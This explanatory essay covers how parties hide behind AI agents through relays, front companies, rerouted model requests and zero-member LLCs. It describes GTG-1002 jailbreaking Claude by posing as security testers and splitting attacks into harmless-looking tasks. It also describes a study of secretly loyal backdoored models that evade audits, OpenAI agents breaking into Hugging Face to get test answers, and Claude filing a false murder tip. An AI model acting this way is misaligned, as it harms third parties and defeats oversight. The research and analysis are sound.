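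This kind of evidence is unavailable if the vendor does not keep the text. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the vendor does not store what they send. Anthropic found a platform that used a zero-retention service to conceal the work of dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it could connect to the platform. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

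A vendor may also be able to read an agent's conversations without recognizing their purpose. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, mostly through accounts from relay networks, while the apps promised that everyone was human. The studio's standing instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic's investigators concluded that no single conversation showed the deception or the charges to users. The studio also hired real people for the video calls that might have exposed the scheme. A vendor could face the same difficulty in the invented chain, where the ministry's agent spends weeks winning a victim's trust.

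Identifying the person who typed the instructions may not reveal the principal. Anthropic says some scientists who use its models may not know what their research is for. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. Even if investigators knew exactly who such a user was, the user would sincerely deny working on weapons.

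### Naming the companies behind the accounts

The largest published attempts to name the parties behind relay accounts concern distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but American vendors forbid competitors to distil them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with it.

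VentureBeat reported that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges. For the other two firms, The Hacker News (2026) reported over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. A single network of relays managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning accounts one by one would have achieved little.

Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. Timing was another clue. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the work through to the launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This suggests one organisation with a plan, since thousands of unconnected customers would probably have switched more gradually.

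Outsiders cannot check this conclusion, because the logs belong to Anthropic and it published only totals and the kinds of evidence it used. Anthropic also competes with the three firms and has a commercial interest in stopping them. None of the firms had responded publicly or answered reporters' questions by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

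Qian argues that the account networks form a much larger market than Anthropic and the White House describe. Both present the networks as built by a few laboratories to copy American models, whereas Qian sees them as serving anyone who pays. If Qian is right, a network of 20,000 accounts could carry one laboratory's requests alongside those of thousands of students. Proof that the laboratory used the network would not show that the laboratory ran it or sent all of its traffic.

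Anthropic's September report partly supports this. In it, Anthropic accuses people affiliated with Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it had measured, with more than 151 million Claude exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in those pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account therefore no longer identifies a single user, so Anthropic has to attribute each request separately. Anthropic says it is highly confident that it has named the right companies, and tries to trace a whole network to an organisation before acting against it.

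American agencies have made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and two others, and says that relays "undermine traceability". The agencies list the models that each firm copied and judge that the Chinese government was likely aware. This makes the accusations more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the American AI companies told them. Even if the government was aware, that alone would not show that it directed the accounts as their principal.

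### MiniMax's alleged shell company

The September report also alleges a method closer to the CIA's. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose who owns it. The relay sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

Anthropic infers from this product range that MiniMax created the relay to collect its customers' exchanges with American models and train on them. This is reasonable, because an AI company that only wanted to earn money as a reseller would probably sell its own models too. But Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly, so a relay with no hidden owner might also sell only American ones. The product range therefore doesn't show that MiniMax owns the relay. It is evidence of the relay's purpose only if MiniMax does own it, and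 Anthropic offers no evidence of that. It does not name the shell company, cite a company register or describe a payment, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the link.

If the accusation is true, the arrangement resembles Crypto AG more than Air America, because the relay's customers would be paying a company whose hidden owner stored their prompts. The front would deceive both the customers, who would not know who was reading their work, and the American vendors, who would not know that a competitor was collecting their models' answers. Anthropic refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, but it can apply that rule only when it knows who owns a company.

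### A false identity for the model

The people behind a 2025 espionage campaign deceived both the AI model and its vendor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while the human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

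Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms who were testing a client's defences. Real security firms do this routinely, and the technical steps are much the same whether or not the client has agreed. The operators also used software to divide each attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude was therefore in much the same position as the Crypto AG sales staff who did not know about the weaknesses.

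An intelligence officer who poses as a consultant needs an employer that will confirm the story to anyone who calls, but GTG-1002's operators apparently needed only to type their claim. A human contractor who received the same request could have asked for the client's written permission or called the client, but Claude had little to go on except what the operators wrote. The deception worked long enough for them to start the campaign. The sustained scale of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

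Anthropic calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not give its evidence for the link to the state, or say whose names were on the accounts or how the operators paid. The campaign is good evidence that a user can mislead a model about who they are, but it provides much less evidence about whether the users also hid behind a front company or a relay.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more grounds for attributing a Russian campaign. One operator spoke Russian and used a recognisable online name. The targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts, which would interest the Russian state. The methods also fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic calls its finding "consistent with" a link to that group. This caution is sensible, because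 language, targets and methods can show that a state is the most likely principal but not who gave the order.

### North Korean companies with invented staff

North Korean hackers have used AI to make front companies look more real. In April 2025 the security firm Silent Push described three such companies, BlockNovas, SoftGlide and Angeloper Agency, which posed as cryptocurrency businesses. The hackers advertised jobs at these companies and infected applicants' computers during the supposed hiring process. They used AI-generated pictures for many of the "employees".

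Reuters found registration papers for BlockNovas in New Mexico and for SoftGlide in New York, but could not locate the people named in them. BlockNovas's listed address in South Carolina appeared to be an empty lot on Google Maps. The FBI seized the company's web domain the same month. One of Brewster Jennings's problems was that nobody visibly worked there. BlockNovas solved this with AI, but an address check exposed both companies.

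North Korea also sends IT workers into remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, and takes much of their pay. In June 2025 American prosecutors announced charges over a scheme in which workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. Helpers in the United States set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers appear to belong to American businesses.

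That case did not depend on AI, but two months later Anthropic reported that other North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Their employers received working code and fluent messages, while the workers' requests for help producing them went to Anthropic.

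## How the developer of an AI agent can be hidden

A company can hide a model's developer from users by putting its own name on the model or by not saying where the model came from. Someone harmed by a faulty agent may then complain to the wrong developer, and a user who chose one developer to keep their data away from another may end up sending it to the developer they wanted to avoid.

### Kimi and DeepSeek answers allegedly written by Claude

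In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of silently forwarding customers' requests to Claude and displaying Claude's replies as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a relay network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account would have averaged five or six requests a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary customer.

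In rerouting, Claude does the customer's task itself, whereas distillation produces a model that then works without Claude. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did both, by saving some of the rerouted exchanges and extracting Claude's reasoning from them to train a model. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text, so Moonshot allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

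DeepSeek's alleged rerouting was more selective. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified outside programming tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent requests from some of those tools' users to Claude. A programmer who set Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, to use a DeepSeek model could therefore have received answers from Claude. Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek a distillation campaign of more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July, but does not say how many of them were rerouted requests.

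Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside business hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites Bloomberg. China's Commerce Ministry has called American officials' claims about distillation baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry was responding to American agencies' earlier accusations about copying models, not to the charge that Chinese companies had rerouted their own customers.

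TMTPost's *Anthropic之恶*, a Chinese opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, objects that no third party has checked Anthropic's figures and that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published them. Both objections are fair. Anthropic could read the requests that reached Claude but could not see a Kimi customer's screen, and it does not explain how it knows what the customer received. The customer's next message might have shown this, for example by quoting something that only Claude had written.

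Anthropic separates the two practices in its accusations. It says that Xiaomi, another Chinese company, replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but that it found no indication that Xiaomi gave those customers Claude's answers. This makes the charge against Moonshot somewhat more credible, since Anthropic did not accuse every company of the same thing. How much Kimi depended on Claude is still unknown, because nobody has published how many requests Kimi handled itself over the same ten days.

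### Undisclosed base models and anonymous releases

A company can also build its product on another developer's model without naming that developer, often lawfully. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A user soon found a Kimi identifier in the tool's traffic. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have mentioned it from the start. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised. Because Cursor had done a lot of further training, both companies were developers of Composer 2, but customers had been told only about Cursor at launch.

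Some developers release a model anonymously, usually to test it before launch. In April 2025 OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' models, offered a free model called Quasar Alpha and said only that it came from a partner laboratory. Users could not identify the developer receiving their prompts until later that month, when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and OpenRouter disclosed that Quasar Alpha had been an early version of it. OpenRouter had known the developer's identity all along and could have given it to a court.

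A single product may also use several undisclosed models. The Chinese studio that used Claude to play invented people on dating apps also used another developer's model to suggest replies for the real people it hired, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers because no developer could see the whole operation from its own logs.

The model may change from one request to the next. The platform that used zero-retention services to conceal life scientists' work had a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's developer later wrote a test that failed if certain biology prompts reached Claude. Someone who asked the platform an ordinary question might correctly conclude that Claude had answered it, but wrongly assume that Claude also handled the dangerous work.

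### Models trained to favour a hidden party

Even a user who knows who trained a model may not know whose interests it serves. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to follow its user's instructions normally. An employee with access to the training process or a supplier of training data could try to create one.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician to find out whether auditors would notice. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. With everyone else it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

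The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user as intended. In others, it refused because the user had not expressed such views or the politician was somebody else. These refusals taught the models to be selective. A version trained without them also showed the loyalty in about a fifth of the conversations where it should not have.

All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of 200 test conversations designed to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the trigger, and in at most one in 100 that involved a different politician. An AI model scored the conversations. When Lamerton and Roger compared its scores with human labels on 50 conversations, 45 matched and the other five were false positives, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

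The auditors tested the models without looking at their internal workings. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of an answer for it to continue, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing with these methods, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When auditors knew the name, the most successful method worked in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most of the other methods worked in far fewer.

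An automated auditing program called Petri did little better. Without the politician's name, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones. Even with both the name and the trigger, when it was practically asking for the behaviour, its scores did not consistently separate the loyal medium-sized model from the untrained one. The smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of these attempts, more often than the version trained to be loyal. An investigator would be trying to discover the name of the favoured party, so these audits would be most useful to someone who already had a suspect.

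Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for anything concerning, and it picked out harmful examples even when they made up only a small part of the set. It became less precise as the share of harmful examples fell towards 3 percent, but models trained on these diluted sets still showed the loyalty in 55 to 65 percent of triggering conversations. A developer can use this check to catch a dishonest employee or supplier. Outsiders rarely have the training data, and a developer that created the loyalty on purpose has no reason to share it.

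The study shows that someone who controls part of a model's training can create a narrow loyalty that common outside tests miss. It does not show that any company or state has done this to a model in public use. The models were fairly small by current standards, and they only talked to users, whereas an AI agent could act on a loyalty through its tools. Audits with more access may detect such loyalties more reliably. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a hidden objective by examining a model's internal workings, although direct questioning had never revealed it.

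### Testing which model is answering

Model fingerprinting means trying to identify a model by the way it answers. One of its main uses is to check whether a relay is supplying the model it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this built from facts that a model has only partly learned.

Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and a single model may answer a very obscure question differently each time. For some questions in between, perhaps about the length of a minor river, one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others give different ones.

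To build a fingerprint, the auditor prompts the genuine model, through an official service, to propose numerical facts of this kind, and keeps those for which its answers stay the same when the instructions or settings change. The auditor then asks all the questions again to measure how often the model's answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer on 4.3 percent of its 681 questions. To allow for chance in this measurement, the test uses an upper confidence bound, p₀, which is a little over 6 percent here.

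The auditor then puts the same questions to the relay. If k of its n valid answers differ from the recorded ones, the auditor calculates the chance of seeing at least that many mismatches if the relay's true mismatch rate were p₀. This is Pr(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀. If it is below 5 percent, the relay's model is classified as different.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 models, pairing them as a dishonest seller might, with a substitute that was cheaper or in the same price range. The test caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a genuine model against itself. In the same 16 checks, an older method called LLMmap wrongly flagged five genuine models, and another, IRIS, flagged four. A test with a false alarm rate of one in ten would still raise no false alarms in 16 checks about 19 percent of the time,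 but another 28 checks on a larger group of models in September 2026 produced none either.

Several rival methods did even worse when the researchers changed the model's instructions and settings, as honest businesses often do. One of them, MET, raised 29 false alarms in 30 checks, while the new test raised none. Once the fingerprint exists, checking a relay with the new test costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the September tests.

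On real relays, the test flagged 7 of 28 models across six platforms. Sellers had advertised six of the seven as Claude. On one platform, nearly half the answers from a supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the genuine model's. This is hard to explain innocently, but Fang and colleagues say that a flag shows only an inconsistency and that other evidence is needed to find its cause.

Rerouting of the kind alleged against Moonshot would be harder to check, because the test needs a trustworthy official service for comparison, and here the official service is under suspicion. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing a hosted model with an authentic copy that the auditor runs. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, but TMTPost gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so few auditors could afford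 to run it.

A seller can also substitute the model for only some requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, a version of the test that sends each question twice could detect this 95 percent of the time if the seller diverted at least 15 to 55 percent of requests, depending on the models. The simulated seller chose these requests at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might instead recognise test questions and treat them differently.

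DeepSeek's alleged filter would have defeated a simple audit, even if DeepSeek didn't design it to. If an auditor had sent factual questions through DeepSeek's ordinary interface instead of a programming tool, DeepSeek's own model would have answered them and passed. To catch the substitution, the auditor would have had to send the questions through Claude Code or a similar tool and be among the users DeepSeek selected.

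### From the model to the person giving instructions

The victim in the invented chain could not run these tests, because a fraudster's agent has no reason to answer hundreds of questions about minor rivers. Even if the victim learned that Claude had written the emails, the logs could be with Anthropic, Amazon or Google, which all host Claude models. With an open-weight model, the logs could be with a small hosting company or the ministry itself.

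An investigator who correctly identified both the model and the vendor would still have to find the account holder and the principal. Moonshot allegedly rerouted the requests of one customer who had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked a model they thought was Kimi whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judges that this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, but does not explain why. The footage, some of it from cameras outside military facilities, would have been a better clue than the account, which belonged to a relay network. If the allegation is right, an investigator who traced the account records back to Moonshot would have found the company that forwarded the instructions, but not the person who gave them.

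## Where the comparison with espionage holds and where it fails

An intelligence service that sends an officer abroad under non-official cover has to supply a false identity, an employer, a source of money and a way to pass on instructions. A principal who wants to hide behind an AI agent has to arrange much the same things.

| Espionage | AI agent | Does it do the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover identity | The account that calls the model | Partly. Both put another name in the records, but the agent's victims never see the account |
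| Cover employer | A front company that holds the account or buys access from a reseller | Yes, wherever somebody checks who the customer is |
| Funding made to look like ordinary income | A payment card, a payment app or cryptocurrency | Yes, though the sums are usually smaller |
| Instructions from a handler, the colleague who directs the officer | Prompts | Only if the principal runs the model privately. Otherwise the vendor receives them too |

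### What the two chains share

The front company is the closest match. In both chains, it serves as a plausible answer when an immigration official or an AI vendor asks who the customer is. A registration, an address and a willing director are enough to pass a basic check in either case. A telephone call was enough to expose Brewster Jennings, and it would also expose an equally thin company with an AI account.

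Funding works similarly but is easier to hide, because access to a model costs far less than an officer's salary. An AI agent is less help in hiding the proceeds of a fraud, because the ministry in the invented chain still needs a bank account in somebody's name.

An intelligence officer shows the same cover identity to neighbours, the bank and the border police. An AI agent has two identities, the persona its victim sees and the account name its vendor sees, and they need not have anything in common. The account keeps working if a victim exposes the persona, and if the vendor bans the account, the agent can continue the conversation under the same persona through another one. Fingerprints can connect an officer's old cover to a new one, but a vendor has to look for shared equipment, payment cards or habits to link two accounts.

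### The vendor's copy of the instructions

The comparison fails for prompts. Outsiders normally learn what an intelligence service told its officer only by intercepting the message or finding an insider who will talk. But someone who uses a hosted model sends every instruction in plain language to an outside company, which usually receives the agent's results too. The company can read these messages and check them for signs of misuse. Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 depended on this kind of access.

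Relays and zero-retention agreements weaken the vendor's record, but a principal can avoid creating one by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. No vendor then receives the prompts, asks for a name or bans the account, so the instructions are as private as the CIA's were.

Other traces remain. The agent still needs a mail provider, and a fraud needs a bank, and both keep customer records. If the ministry rents its computers, the hosting company has a record of the account and payment, though it may never see a prompt. The instructions may also survive on the ministry's machine, much as proof of who owned the CIA's companies was kept in a CIA safe. Police who seized that machine might find everything, but they would first have to locate it, and it may be in a country that refuses to help.

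A principal that runs a model privately needs hardware and skilled staff, and cannot use closed models such as Claude. GTG-1002's operators presumably thought Claude was worth the risk that Anthropic would notice them, but investigators cannot rely on other states to make the same choice. A ministry can afford to run its own model more easily than a student or a small-time fraudster can, so rules that work through vendors may miss the principals with the most to hide.

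### Nobody to question

An officer under non-official cover knows who employs them, even while denying it. Police can try to get the name by questioning the officer for months or offering a deal. An AI agent may never have received its principal's name. In the invented chain, its instructions come from the trading company's staff, who have no reason to mention the ministry. If investigators asked the agent whom it worked for, it could repeat what was in its instructions, refuse to answer or make something up.

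Investigators who obtain an AI agent's files have one advantage over someone interrogating a spy, because they can read the agent's instructions word for word. Those instructions may accidentally reveal the principal, but a careful principal can write a false story into them, as GTG-1002's operators did when they posed as security testers.

AI agents also reduce the number of insiders who could talk. The ministry still needs a few people to set up the company and write the instructions, but they can keep a secret more easily than the staff of an airline.

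### One front for thousands of agents

Intelligence services reuse front companies, but each officer needs a plausible job there, and a consulting firm with one telephone cannot credibly employ forty consultants. The trading company, by contrast, could run thousands of AI agents through a single account, each writing to a different victim under a different name. But if the vendor discovered what the account was for, it could link all the agents at once, including those whose victims had noticed nothing.

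A principal could avoid this by giving each agent its own company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) noted that some jurisdictions would form a company for as little as $70. Meow, which provides business bank accounts, now lets a customer's AI agent form a company and open its account in one conversation (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). In its advertising, Meow suggests a separate company for every agent.

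An honest business might want this to keep its accounts separate. It would also help someone in hiding by reducing the reuse that exposed many earlier fronts. The companies might still share an address, a formation service or a director, because finding people willing to lend their names is harder than forming companies.

### Harm that nobody ordered

When police catch an officer copying secret documents, they can reasonably assume that some intelligence service wanted them. They can't assume the same about an AI agent's actions, because an agent may delete files or break into a computer after receiving vague instructions or finding a harmful shortcut to a harmless goal. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so it would have been wrong to presume that a hostile government was behind it.

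Signs of planning are better evidence of a hidden principal than the harm is. In the invented chain, the agent targets one victim for weeks, and the money goes to a bank account that somebody opened in advance. A malfunction is unlikely to explain both.

Because AI agents can malfunction, guilty principals also have a new excuse. A company whose agent is caught can admit to running it and say that it went wrong, which will sometimes be true, whereas a government whose officer is caught usually has to deny any connection. The prompts would help to show whether anyone had asked for the harm, so losing the vendor's record also makes this excuse harder to check.

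### Bayern's company without members

Every chain described so far ends with a person or a state. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern argued that American law already permits a company with nobody at the end of the chain.

An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common American form of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Software cannot own property or enter contracts in its own right, but an LLC can. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out a way to combine the two:

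1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's equipment, and any intellectual property that might restrict its use, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The software's decisions bind a company that can buy a house or hire a lawyer, though the software gains no rights of its own. Bayern's early example was a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to restock them. Other people could still sue the company, and regulators could act against it.

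The founder's withdrawal is the contested step. Bayern relied on a model law, adopted by several states, that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The law also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not on the list. Bayern concluded that a founder could remove the limit in the agreement and leave the company permanently without members, but acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight.

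One willing state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, even when the company does business elsewhere.

### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) disputes this reading of the law. Bayern's 2019 reply reports its main objections. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that it stops being an LLC when the last member leaves. The statutes also refer throughout to members or managers who run the company. Scherer thinks courts would reject a company run by software as an absurd result that the legislatures never intended.

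Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law describes when an LLC survives without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But most of these laws seem intended for temporary gaps in membership, such as when somebody registers a company now and plans to use it later. A court could accept those gaps and still refuse to let software run a company without members forever.

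Bayern doubts that a court would want to intervene once the company had done business. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours sue eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered or who should get the house. This is a good reason not to undo an honest purchase, but it would be a weaker one if the company had defrauded the seller.

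Bayern also describes a version that avoids the dispute over members. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human member. LoPucki considers Bayern's original reading of the statutes questionable but thinks this version would probably work in all or nearly all American states.

A founder could even keep human members as powerless strawmen for a company that nobody directs. In another of Bayern's examples, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, requires 990 of them to approve any change, and pays 20 of them to vote no. Bayern adds that a dishonest founder could give a false name for the member, since operating agreements are private and outsiders would struggle to discover the truth.

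### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if software makes its decisions and no human can change the software. He expects such companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Prosecutors cannot threaten software with prison, and it has no friends or relatives to shame it. It could also copy itself into companies in several countries, so closing one would leave the others running.

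A company would also give the software an identity. Software that poses as a human risks exposure because the person it claims to be either does not exist or is somebody else. A properly registered company is a real legal person, and its customers are used to dealing with changing representatives. The company would therefore give the software cover, as a cover employer does for an intelligence officer, without anyone having to forge a document.

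Some founders might want to escape blame. LoPucki describes a founder who gives the software a broad goal, such as making money, and surrenders control before it commits a crime. Prosecutors might then be unable to prove the founder's intent, though they could perhaps charge recklessness. Bayern points out that an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs, so a designer who negligently released a dangerous system could still have to pay damages.

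Bayern also argues that software gains little from a company without members, because one willing human can already give it almost the same powers. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator might have scruples or fear arrest. Bayern's point seems stronger for a state that wants to hide, because it will probably want to change its targets and could not do so if it really gave up control of the company.

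The ministry would do better to use a company that only appears to have nobody behind it, and secretly keep the passwords to the software. Investigators who checked the company's records would find an operating agreement and a founder who had left, and might wrongly conclude that nobody was giving instructions.

LoPucki doubts that any one state could prevent these companies, because states compete to register businesses and earn fees from them. A founder who dislikes one state's rules can register in another and still do business in the first. Company fees and taxes made up 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. LoPucki also registered a corporation in Delaware to test whether it needed a human director. Its charter put an LLC in charge instead of a board, and the state accepted the filing.

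### What courts, legislatures and registries have decided

No American court appears to have decided whether software can control an LLC with no human members. The nearest cases concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which operate partly through code on a blockchain. *Suing a DAO* (Christopher, 2025) examined eleven lawsuits against them and found that no existing form of business fitted DAOs perfectly. DAOs usually have human participants, so the lawsuits do not settle Bayern's question.

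State legislatures have taken different approaches. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge Blog, 2021), Bayern described new laws in Vermont and Wyoming as almost safe harbours for these methods. Idaho and Utah have laws against AI personhood, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Such laws may not stop Bayern's method, which uses the LLC's legal personhood rather than giving the software its own.

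Delaware is considering a new type of company, the "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage from day to day (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). It would have a single member responsible for giving it enough capital, and it would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for its debts only if they failed to fund it adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. Such companies could operate only in a supervised trial lasting 30 months.

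The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires the member to swear that it can shut the agent down. Bayern's founder could not do this after withdrawing. But the member must be a Delaware company or other organisation, not an individual. The application must include a contact person and the legal history of key personnel, but the bill does not expressly require it to identify the member's owners. The committee that approves applications can ask for more. If it did not, a front company with a respectable nominee might qualify.

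The bill is not yet law, and Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will probably not consider it until 2027. Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to that revenue. She and John Nay, whose company leads the project with the state, also warn that the business will otherwise move offshore. Both arguments fit LoPucki's account of how states compete. Jenkins (2026) questions why anyone would want to protect the owners of such software, and reports that the law scholar Ann Lipton doubts the new type of company would protect them.

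Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that agentic AI probably could not start an LLC because the process involves "human touches", according to GovTech. Meow began selling LLC formation by AI agents in May 2026. The developer of an AI agent called Manfred says the agent formed its own corporation without human intervention, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. But an agent can complete the forms for a company that a human owns. Even if nobody owns the company, a registry does not rule that the company is valid by accepting its papers, and a court may have to decide whether it is valid when somebody sues.

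## Tracing an agent's act to the account behind it

The most direct way to look for a hidden principal is to trace the agent's act to the account that made its model calls and ask who holds that account. Two incidents in July 2026 showed how slow this can be even when nobody is hiding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the two companies needed a week to connect the break-in to OpenAI. A Claude model sent a false murder tip to a police website in Philadelphia, and the city's police did not learn about the tip for almost twelve weeks.

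### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, then reported it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had logged more than 17,000 events and used them to work out how the intruder got in, which credentials (passwords and access keys) it had touched, and that it was an autonomous AI system. But the company did not know which model the system used, or even whether a vendor hosted the model or the attacker ran an open-weight one privately.

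OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, because its own systems held records of what the agents had been doing. It was the developer, the vendor and the account holder. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this message to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

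An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server, so its records contained a fairly direct clue to OpenAI. It is unclear whether anyone had recognised the clue before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July.

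Some of the agents' earlier activity took much longer to come out. In mid-September, CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers who reviewed this activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May.

### The tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating it might have information about one of the murders listed there. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

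Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had the false tip from the first day, but the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It probably did little harm, because nobody had passed it on to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four types of unintended behaviour, and says the cases it found had minimal impact.

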